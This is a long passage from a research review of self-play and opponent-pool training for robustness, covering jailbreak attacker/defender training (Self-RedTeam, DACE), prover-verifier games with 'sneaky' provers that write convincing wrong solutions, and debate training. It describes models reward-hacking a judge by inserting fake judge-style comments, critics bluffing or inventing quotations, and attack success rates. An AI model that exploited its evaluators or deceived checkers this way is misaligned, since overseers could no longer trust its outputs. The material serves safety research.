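Earlier work had shown that training an agent against one attacker left it vulnerable to a new one. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) instead trained an agent in two small games against a population of opponents, which kept learning too and differed only in their random starting weights. They expected a new attacker, trained in a similar way, to resemble at least one of these opponents.

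Czempin and Gleave trained each agent for 25 million steps, then froze it and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. In a laser tag game, the average attacker needed fewer than 15 million steps to outperform an agent from ordinary self-play. Agents trained against larger populations of opponents were generally harder to outperform, and the attacker needed almost twice as long against an agent trained with 80 opponents.

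This protection took about 2 billion training steps in total, because all 80 opponents trained for as long as the main agent. The training needed for a successful attack fell from about 60% of the defender's total to 1.5%. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the defended agents on average, whereas their average results against self-play agents got worse late in training. Some of the self-play agents were hard to exploit without any special defence.

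In the second game, one player has to work out which of two landmarks is the opponent's target. Training against two opponents made this player much harder to exploit, and training against 4, 8 or 16 brought no clear further benefit. Attackers had to train for at least 25 million steps, as many as the player itself had trained for, to do better against it than its training opponents had.

Czempin and Gleave think the difference arises because the second game has only a few high-level strategies. If so, the number of opponents a defender needs may depend more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on the size of the game. Nobody knows how many distinct strategies Go allows, let alone how many there are for attacking language models.

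### Language models that attack themselves

Developers also train language models to resist prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, usually using a fixed collection of attacks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces that collection with Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model learns to attack and defend at the same time.

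As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to disguise its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model decides whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

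Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely, as scored by the reward model. If any prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt. But the theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and its guarantee doesn't cover a defender that has only stopped losing to its current attacker.

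The table shows how often attacks succeeded in four standard tests against three versions of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. For both trained versions, the training data also included ordinary conversations, to preserve the quality of their answers.

| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
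| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Training against an attacker that kept changing helped in three of the four tests, with about the same total training time. An attacker trained against a fixed defender also varied its attacks much less than Self-RedTeam's attacker did. It used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while Self-RedTeam's attacker used no tactic in more than 30%.

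In Self-RedTeam, the current model writes the attacks at every step and learns from them immediately, and no past attackers are kept. Half of the training prompts are original requests that the attacker leaves unchanged, so they don't preserve its earlier attacks either.

Liu and colleagues also used automated methods that keep revising their attacks. One that works over several turns of conversation succeeded in 76% of cases against the original 14-billion-parameter model and in 66% against the trained one. These methods only adapt their prompts, whereas the Go attackers were new models trained specifically to beat the defender. The trained model might do worse against an attacker of that kind.

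### Keeping a pool of past attacks

Keeping past attackers predates Self-RedTeam. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) applied PSRO to language models that attack and defend. More recent methods mostly store the attacks rather than the models that wrote them, much as CycleGAN stored old images.

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), a model trains against itself and saves the cases where its defence failed. It most often replays those with low rewards and those it has rarely practised. *COPA* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. It keeps a separate buffer of examples for each type of attack and replays those on which the defender has the weakest preference for the safe response.

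Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, combine a pool with a reward for variety. They sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and the attacker gets a bonus for using rare combinations. Successful attacks go into the pool. If a stored attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated probability of success is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

An attack that has worked once starts at 2/3. The system shrinks both counts by 10% every round, so old evidence loses weight. It also adds randomness when choosing attacks, so those with little evidence may be tested again.

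An attack leaves the pool when its estimate drops below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. For example, an attack that works once and then fails in the next two rounds is removed. This keeps the pool small, but if the defender later forgets how to resist a discarded attack, playing against the pool won't reveal this.

Yu and colleagues tested defenders based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 against automated attack methods not used in training. They compared DACE with Self-RedTeam and with *MAGIC* (2026), which trains a separate attacker and defender together. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

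| Attack method | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| X-Teaming (several turns) | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% |

DACE did best against every method, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the pool from that of the variety bonus. Yu and colleagues also played saved attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other, and attackers from earlier rounds succeeded against later defenders at most 1.88% of the time. As in Go, defenders stopped old attackers almost every time, but unfamiliar ones still succeeded often, especially those that spread an attack over several turns.

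### What improves coverage?

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained attackers and defenders together and found that attackers tend to become less varied in training. A bonus for variety can help. Late in training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the combinations in its grid, compared with 46% for MAGIC's, but it used most of them rarely. Measured by entropy, its attacks were about as varied as an even spread over 32 combinations, and MAGIC's over 29. DACE's pool, which keeps old attacks, was equivalent to about 74, so it preserved much more variety than the current attacker had.

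*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) also used collections of varied attacks to make language models more robust. But a grid encourages variety only along the dimensions its designer thought of. DACE's grid describes single messages, and its defender did worst against attacks over several turns.

Dedicated exploiters made AlphaStar's main agents stronger. The Go attackers are good evidence that exploiters can find weaknesses, but not that they can find all of them. Attackers with different starting points won in different ways, so several independent exploiters may find more weaknesses than a single one that keeps training.

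An exploiter also needs enough training. The Go attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their own defenders, but the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat those same defenders even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck. A developer who stopped after the eighth round could easily have concluded from these weak attacks that the defence was working.

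*Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a similar problem with language models, where an attacker that fails every time gets no signal about how to improve. Training the attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust models solved this, and it then succeeded against leading models and defences. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became more robust when developers increased the attacker's search, the amount of self-play and the range of training environments together. This result supports larger budgets but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them.

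A stronger version of a familiar attack can also defeat a defence. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained two models to resist attackers who retrain them to behave deceptively. The defence held at twice the learning rate used in the simulated attacks. At three times the simulated rate, the share of outputs flagged as deceptive rose from 3.3% to 72.9% in one model and from 7.8% to 49.5% in the other.

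Some defences hold up much better than others against attackers that adapt. *SecPO* (2026) trained a model against prompt injection and tested it with three adaptive attacks. The most successful got through 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% against an earlier defence. As in Go, a new attack could do better.

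## What happens when a verifier is trained on past provers?

In the best-known experiment, the verifier became harder to fool over several rounds of training on past provers' solutions. But the experiment didn't include a comparison run without those solutions, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from them.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. They wanted legible solutions, meaning solutions a person or a weaker model can easily check. The prover played one of two roles, depending on its prompt. It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

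### One round of training

Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its training data mixes solutions from the base prover, which has not yet played the game, with solutions from the provers of all previous rounds. Half of each prover's solutions are correct.
2. The prover also starts from its original weights. It learns through PPO to convince the new verifier in both roles.

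Only the mixture of solutions changes from one round to the next. For a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the verifier minimises

−log σ(score of correct − score of wrong) + λ × (average squared score)

where σ converts the difference into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the first term is 0.69, and if the correct solution is ahead by 2, it is 0.13. The second term, weighted by a constant λ, keeps scores close to zero.

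The prover writes a batch of solutions for each problem and role, and the reward for each solution depends on how far its score is above or below the batch average. The table shows the rewards for a batch of four.

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
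| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Every solution that scores below average gets −1, whether or not it fits the role. A sneaky prover is therefore penalized less for a correct solution that scores slightly above average than for an unconvincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward because training worked better when it put convincingness first.

The verifier is trained on the same number of solutions per problem in every round, so solutions from new provers replace some of the old ones. If every prover had an equal share, the base prover and four past provers would each supply a fifth of the data. After nine rounds, each prover's share would fall to a tenth.

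### Fictitious play on one side only

The verifier's training is close to fictitious play, because the verifier learns an approximate best response to the average of all the provers so far. The prover trains only against the newest verifier, which is naive self-play. In full fictitious play, it would face a verifier drawn at random from all the rounds. Robinson's convergence theorem doesn't cover this one-sided version, and it also requires a zero-sum game, which this isn't.

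Whether a record of past provers alone is enough to stop cycling depends on what a single verifier can learn. Suppose there are three tricks for disguising a wrong solution, and the prover always finds one that the newest verifier misses, if there is one. If a verifier can learn all three defences, the prover can succeed at most three times, because each successful trick is added to the record and the next verifier gets its best score by countering everything in the record.

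Now suppose the verifier has room for only two of the three defences. It leaves out the defence against the rarest trick in the record, and the prover uses that trick. The next verifier adds the missing defence but has to drop another. The record soon holds about equal numbers of all three tricks, yet the newest verifier misses the current trick in every round. A developer who instead chose at random among three verifiers, each with a different pair of defences, would catch any trick two-thirds of the time.

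The verifier's weights are reset each time, so the record is also its only memory. Without the record, the prover could alternate between two tricks forever, even if the verifier had enough capacity for all three defences.

It makes sense to treat the two sides differently because a developer wants a verifier that can withstand the best attack on it. That goal suits a game in which the verifier commits first and the prover responds, which game theorists call a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. In its sneaky role, the prover does much the same job as AlphaStar's main exploiters, which also returned to their starting model before each new search.

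### How hard the verifier became to fool

According to OpenAI's research summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), an exploit stops working once solutions that use it enter the verifier's training data. The prover then has to look for a new one.

Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifier's robustness by training new provers, which played only the sneaky role, to attack the verifiers from five rounds. They used three different rewards and counted the training steps each attack needed to succeed. For two of the rewards, an attack succeeded when 95% of the prover's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third reward was the verifier's score, and that attack succeeded when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

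All three attacks generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. The results also depended on the verifier's size:

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 | two of the three attacks still found exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | no attack found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
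| Equal | the verifier did not become more robust, and the provers were accurate but hard to follow |

The smallest verifier may have failed because it lacked the capacity for all the defences it needed. In one run with a verifier of this size, the prover answered a question about a man's age with a long passage about "useful concepts" and a total of 385 dollars. A verifier as large as the prover also failed, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They acknowledge that better training settings might have fixed both failures.

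The attacks are a better test than replaying old solutions, because each attacker could search for something new. But the attackers all started from similar models and trained for a limited number of steps, and the attacks on KataGo show that a defence can seem to hold until an attacker trains for longer. Kirchner and colleagues also don't report how well the last verifier detected the first provers' tricks, which would have been the most direct test of whether the record prevented forgetting.

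The wrong solutions that still fooled the verifier became more subtle. An early one adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then converts three hours into 150 minutes. In a later one, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow correctly from that mistake, and each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

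### Did the solutions become easier for people to check?

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the helpful prover, giving them 45 seconds for each. After they excluded four people who did no better than chance, nearly 16,000 judgements remained. The contractors saw the solutions in random order, and they judged those from later provers faster and more accurately than those from earlier ones. By the last round, the solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and the prover was much better at maths.

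A prover trained only for correct answers became even more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became mostly unintelligible. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

The legible prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a prover trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% and 80%, respectively. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

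The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot study with ten people, accuracy at judging these solutions fell from round to round, which suggests people tend to fall for the same tricks as a small verifier. But the participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline, though practice would normally have improved their accuracy.

### Did the old provers make the difference?

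Kirchner and colleagues report no run in which the verifier trained without the old provers. Comparing the first verifier with later ones doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the old provers, because the first saw only the base prover's solutions, while later verifiers also saw solutions from provers trained to fool them.

A fair comparison would train one verifier on all past provers and another on only the newest prover, with the same number of solutions. Testing each verifier against new attackers could then measure its robustness, and testing it on the saved solutions would show whether it had lost any old defences. In the original study, the amount of training data stayed constant, which at least rules out the explanation that later verifiers did better because they saw more solutions.

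The way the researchers chose the mixture makes the results harder to interpret. They tuned each round's share for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and judged the settings by whether robustness rose across rounds, so the rise at that size is partly a result of selection. They used the same shares for the other sizes without further tuning, which makes the robustness of the verifier with a hundredth of the compute better evidence that the method works. But even this result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the old provers rather than the newest one.

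Developers face the same choice when they repeatedly collect human preferences and train a new reward model, which scores a language model's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes training each reward model from the same base, either on the latest preferences alone or on all those collected so far. The paper's reasoning is that reusing all the data should make it harder for the language model to exploit the reward model's errors.

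The method also requires a known answer for every training problem, because both the verifier's loss and the prover's reward depend on it. Without these answers, a developer could still store old solutions but would not know which ones the verifier should reject. This seriously limits the method's use for overseeing models on problems that people can't solve. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects with known answers would carry over to subjects without them, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this.

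### When the verifier learns style instead of correctness

Most correct solutions come from the helpful role and most wrong ones from the sneaky role, so a verifier can do well in training by recognising which role wrote a solution. Training then does little to make it learn to check the maths.

Suppose every helpful solution is a correct numbered list and every sneaky one is a wrong paragraph. A verifier can then classify every solution correctly by accepting lists and rejecting paragraphs, and this rule fits ten rounds of such solutions as well as it fits one.

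If the sneaky prover switches to lists, the rule fails on all its wrong solutions. But in a record with equal shares from ten provers, those solutions make up only 5% of the data, so the rule is still right 95% of the time. On the newest prover's solutions alone, it would be right only half the time. A longer record can therefore weaken the evidence against a shortcut.

Kirchner and colleagues looked for this problem by training a very small model to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They measured its success by the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 in the last round, so the obvious differences in style had largely disappeared.

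A different reward gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution fitted its role and a fixed penalty otherwise, so fitting the role mattered more than being convincing. Although the verifier still trained on past provers, the number of steps needed to fool it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly settled into separate styles, so the verifier learned little about correctness. They had tuned the mixture for the other reward, though, so poor settings may also have contributed.

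Removing the roles avoids this shortcut. Another experiment trained a single prover only to raise the verifier's score, stopping when its accuracy fell below 20%. Correct and wrong solutions from every stage of the prover's training were then added to the verifier's training data. Over successive rounds, the prover generally took longer to reach the stopping point, but the verifiers did not always become more robust to the other two attacks. In the pilot study, people did not get significantly better at judging this prover's solutions.

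### Training without a record

Anil, Zhang and colleagues had already warned in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) that a verifier might learn to recognise a prover's "tell" instead of checking its proof. They trained small networks by updating the prover and verifier in turn, each against only the other's current version.

In one task, a 10×10 image contains a red or blue plus sign, and the prover always argues that it is blue. The verifier can see only parts of the image, and the prover's message can tell it where to look. If the plus is blue, the prover sends the location of the plus. If the plus is red, the prover sends the location of the most convincing patch it can find, and a good verifier looks there and rejects the claim.

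To test the verifier, Anil and colleagues froze it and gave the prover more training. The verifier was still right every time it answered "blue". When an optimiser adjusted the messages directly to fool the verifier, 99% of the verifier's "blue" answers were right. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover was wrong every time it answered "blue" in these tests.

Ordinary self-play can therefore produce a robust verifier, at least in a small game where the verifier can check the evidence itself. But the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and Anil and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. Their figures show how well this training can work rather than how well the final verifier usually performs.

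A simpler game provably converges without a record of past provers. In that game, the prover has a message that it can send only when its claim is true, so the verifier only has to learn to trust that message and no other. Natural-language solutions offer no such guarantee, because a sneaky prover can copy almost any feature of a good solution.

### A record of successful conversations

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) trained both the verifier and the provers on old data. Their verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with help from one or two provers based on GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically introduced by changing about seven characters.

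Training lasted eight rounds. In each round, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of each model on all the conversations so far in which that model had earned a reward. For the verifier, these were conversations that ended in a correct verdict.

Each model imitates its own past successes instead of searching for a best response to its opponents' average strategy, so this is not quite fictitious play. For example, an argument that convinced the first verifier stays in the prover's data even if it would not convince the eighth.

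Every way of organising the conversation modestly improved accuracy over a verifier trained alone. The two best improved it by about 11%. Both let the verifier ask questions over several turns, one with a single prover and the other with two provers that couldn't communicate with each other. Like Kirchner's study, this one didn't include a comparison with training on only the latest round. Each round also added new problems, so the models had more data as well as a longer history.

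Keeping only successful conversations made some verifiers reject too many programs. Suppose half the programs are correct, and a verifier accepts 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the buggy ones. It then correctly accepts 10% of all programs and correctly rejects 47.5%, so rejections make up 83% of its next training set. Training on these examples makes it even more likely to reject, and the old conversations reinforce the bias.

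Hammond and Adam-Day saw this pattern in debate and in the verifier trained alone. To correct it, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in 80% of conversations at first, then reduced that share to zero over training. This had mixed effects on average accuracy, but for every form of conversation they used, it reduced the proportion of programs the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. The record had preserved the verifier's bias along with its skills, and fixing the bias required correct labels.

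The same researchers also trained small networks to decide whether two graphs have the same structure, with each side learning only against its current opponent. A verifier that could question a single prover became nearly perfect. As with the coloured plus signs, the task had a simple checking procedure that the verifier could discover.

### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by training a solver for correctness, then freezing it and training a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. A faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky one argues for a wrong answer.

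| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's reproduction of Kirchner's method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly have lost much accuracy. It is unclear how much easier its solutions are to check, because Kim and Lee did no human study. One published example asks for the total number of books borrowed over two days, with 42 on the first day and three times as many on the second. In the final round, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same steps but answers 126, so a reader has to add the two numbers to tell which answer is right.

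Kim and Lee's reproduction of Kirchner's method stopped at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores in the time allowed. OpenAI describes a similar point as the end of training, but here the helpful prover still got most problems wrong. Kim and Lee used different models and changed several details, so the helpful prover's low accuracy may not be typical of the original method. They suggest that letting the prover reason before it writes its solution might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

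Kim and Lee's verifier trained on stored outputs from every round, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before. In round 8, half of its data came from the newest translators, about 6% from those of round 5, and 0.2% from the original ones. The newest opponent therefore always gets at least half the weight, whereas in fictitious play its share keeps shrinking. When Hernandez and colleagues favoured recent opponents this strongly in rock-paper-scissors, the cycling returned.

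Kim and Lee describe their training as stable, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They did not compare their weights with equal ones. They also did not test the last verifier against the earliest translators, so the results don't show whether those translators could still fool it.

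## Do language-model debaters cycle, and would past opponents help them?

In 2026, researchers trained a language model to debate and saw no clear cycling, but they compared only versions from nearby points in training. They did not test a pool of past opponents. The main fault they found was a critic that exploits the judge, and training against past opponents cannot fix that.

### One model as solver and critic

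In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both sides of a debate about competition-style maths problems. The solver writes a solution, and the critic argues that it is wrong. Both can reason privately first, but the judge sees only what they choose to present.

The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. It gives eight separate verdicts on whether the solver's final answer is correct, and the solver's reward is the fraction of "correct" verdicts. If six of the eight verdicts are "correct", the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Apart from penalties for breaking format and length rules, the two rewards add up to 1, so the game has the same best responses and equilibria as a zero-sum game. This is plain self-play, because each side always faces the current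 version of the other.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways to train the solver. In the first, the same judge scored each solution without a critic. In the second, the reward came from the known answers, which the other two methods used only to measure accuracy. The table shows each method's highest accuracy on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
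|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The judge model solves 66.7% of these problems on its own, and the model it supervised soon did better.

The change in accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge. For example, it inserted comments made to look like the judge's, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This makes training with a critic much safer for a developer without known answers, who can't tell when accuracy starts to fall.

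The comparison pools three training runs for the judge alone and four for debate, which had different settings. The known-answer figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Looking for cycles

When two sides train together, the solver's win rate can stay level even though both are changing quickly. Kenton and colleagues therefore took checkpoints from one debate run and played each solver against critics saved 5% of training earlier, at the same point, and 5% later.

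Later solvers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against a fixed solver until about 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling.

The fading progress is some evidence against a fast cycle. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, each new version beats the last, so comparisons between consecutive versions would keep showing progress.

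A slow cycle would be much harder to detect. Suppose the solver and critic circle as in the disc game and take all of training to complete one cycle. The score is then highest between opponents 25% of training apart, which is a quarter-turn. Opponents 5% of training apart are separated by 18 degrees, where the score is 31% of its maximum. If a solver's win rate were 10 percentage points lower against a critic from 25% of training earlier, it would change by about 3 points against a critic 5% of training away, which is easy to miss in noisy results.

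Matches within the window also provide little evidence about forgetting. A solver might stop guarding against a line of criticism that the critic abandoned early in training, and only a match between a late solver and an early critic would reveal this. Checkpoints at every 5% of training give 20 solvers and 20 critics, or 400 possible pairings. A window of 5% on either side covers 58 of them.

Cycling might be less common here than in prover-verifier training because the judge is frozen. Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier in every round, so it could lose a defence it once had. A transcript that fails to convince a frozen judge early in training will also fail later, so any cycle has to come from the solver and the critic. But these two share one set of weights, and Kenton and colleagues note that learning one role may interfere with the other.

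### Does the critic have to keep learning?

Training a critic alongside the solver slows the solver's training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Debate therefore took more steps to reach its peak than training with the judge alone.

A frozen critic would avoid much of this burden, but in preliminary experiments frozen critics worked about as well as having no critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train together with the solver.

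The result doesn't show whether past critics would help as additional opponents. A frozen critic is a single opponent that was never trained against this solver. It and the frozen judge form a fixed scoring system whose weaknesses the solver can learn. An opponent pool, by contrast, keeps growing as the critic improves, and the current critic usually still plays many of the games.

Evidence also suggests that a critic can help without training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated debate training without changing any weights. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged every solution-critique pair. The group imitated a trained solver by picking the best of several solutions, and a trained critic by picking the most damaging of several critiques.

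The choice of critique could change which solution wins. Suppose the judge gives one solution scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 after three different critiques, and gives another 0.6 after all three. If an untrained critic picks critiques at random, the first solution wins with an average of 0.7 against 0.6. The second wins if the critic always finds the most damaging critique, because the first then scores only 0.3.

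In the tests, adding an ordinary critic improved the solver's accuracy, but optimising the critic made no measurable difference. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this.

The two tests put very different amounts of pressure on the critic, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions can only find tricks that the model already uses fairly often. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common, as it did with the fake comments from the judge. A frozen critic may be good enough until the solver learns its weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a trained critic may become useful only under stronger optimisation.

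If a developer wanted to add past opponents, the training method of Kenton and colleagues would lose less training data than is usual in most games. For each training example, the method picks one turn of the debate at random, samples several versions of it, and updates the model on that turn only. When it picks the solver's turn, the critic's reply affects the reward but provides no training data. A saved critic could therefore write that reply without reducing the amount of training data, as saved opponents do in ordinary self-play.

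When the critic's turn is picked, the developer doesn't need to run the old solver, because the solver writes first and its old solutions can be read from a file. Only the saved critics would still have to run as models.

### Why old opponents cannot correct a bad judge

Without a length limit on its critiques, the critic soon won almost every debate. Its critiques grew longer, and the judge tended to believe long critiques whether or not they were right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words.

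The following invented game shows why training against past opponents would not have helped. The critic can write an honest critique or a long bluff, and the table gives the probability that the judge accepts the solution.

| | Honest critique | Long bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong solution | 20% | 10% |

The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution, so its best response is to bluff whether the solution is correct or wrong. The solver does better with a correct solution whether or not the critic bluffs. The game therefore has a single equilibrium, in which the solver gives a correct solution and the critic bluffs. Self-play, fictitious play and double oracle all reach it almost immediately without cycling, and exploitability is zero.

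This result is a complete success by every measure of training against past opponents, but the judge now rejects 80% of correct solutions. The error is in the payoffs, because the judge rewards the bluff every time. Training against past opponents only changes which strategies each side practises against, so it doesn't correct this error.

The bluff also weakens the solver's incentive to be correct. Being correct raises the solver's chance of acceptance by 70 percentage points against an honest critic, but by only 10 against a bluffing one. If the bluff worked equally well against all solutions, correctness would bring no reward, and accuracy could collapse.

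An opponent pool could reduce this second effect. If a fifth of the solver's games were against early critics that had not yet learned to bluff, correctness would be worth 22 points on average instead of 10. But this works only if the developer samples old critics without regard to their results. Methods that favor strong opponents would mostly select bluffing critics, because critics that have learned to fool the judge are the hardest to beat. In a pool with equal numbers of honest and bluffing critics, AlphaStar's rule of weighting opponents by (1 − x)² would give the bluffers 98% of a correct solver's games, and PSRO would give them all the weight.

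Changing the critic's instructions doesn't help much either. One prompt in the study told the critic to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way, pointing out real gaps but also quibbling over the wording of problems.

The judge can also fail to reward a critic that is right. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge was apparently too noisy, or its verdicts too hard to change, for the critic to learn how to persuade it.

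Changing the rules of the debate did help. A word limit prevents long bluffs, although it may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge by making it answer in under 50 words without reasoning first, and the critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. When they added a third turn for the solver to answer the critique, solvers trained under the weak judge became nearly as accurate as those trained under the normal judge in two-turn debates.

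A better judge would help too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate works better than hearing a single model argue its case only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. A developer could also train the judge on past critics' bluffs, much as Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on past provers. Past critics would then help by teaching the judge, but the developer would need to know which critiques were wrong.

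Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will eventually find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. A judge's flaws may also be unusually easy to learn. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same trick often works on every question, whereas different mathematical problems require different skills.

### Other debate training

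Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment as the closest to their own. It also used reinforcement learning to train a solver and a critic on maths problems under a weaker judge. The critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In debates with two turns each, it would first agree with the solution and then attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions while the solver's accuracy kept rising. This fits the invented game above, where the solver still earns a small reward for being correct when the critic bluffs.

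Here, too, each side faced only the current version of the other. Kenton and colleagues think the easier problems may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The model could already solve most of them, so the researchers had to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael had earlier trained a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to debate questions about short stories (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Two copies of the model defended different answers, one right and one wrong, and the judge could see only the passages of the story that they quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its answer, so the game was zero-sum.

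Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, brought no such improvement. The debaters learned from debates between copies of the same model, and training did not use past checkpoints.

Arnesen and colleagues used checkpoints to measure progress, in a round-robin tournament where every model debated every other. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefited from an answer that was easier to defend. This format includes the matches between distant versions that the later study left out. However, the win rates reported for each checkpoint come from Elo ratings, which give each model a single number and so can't represent a cycle like the one among the three Go programs. Finding a cycle requires examining the individual match results.

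### Does a wider range of opponents help?

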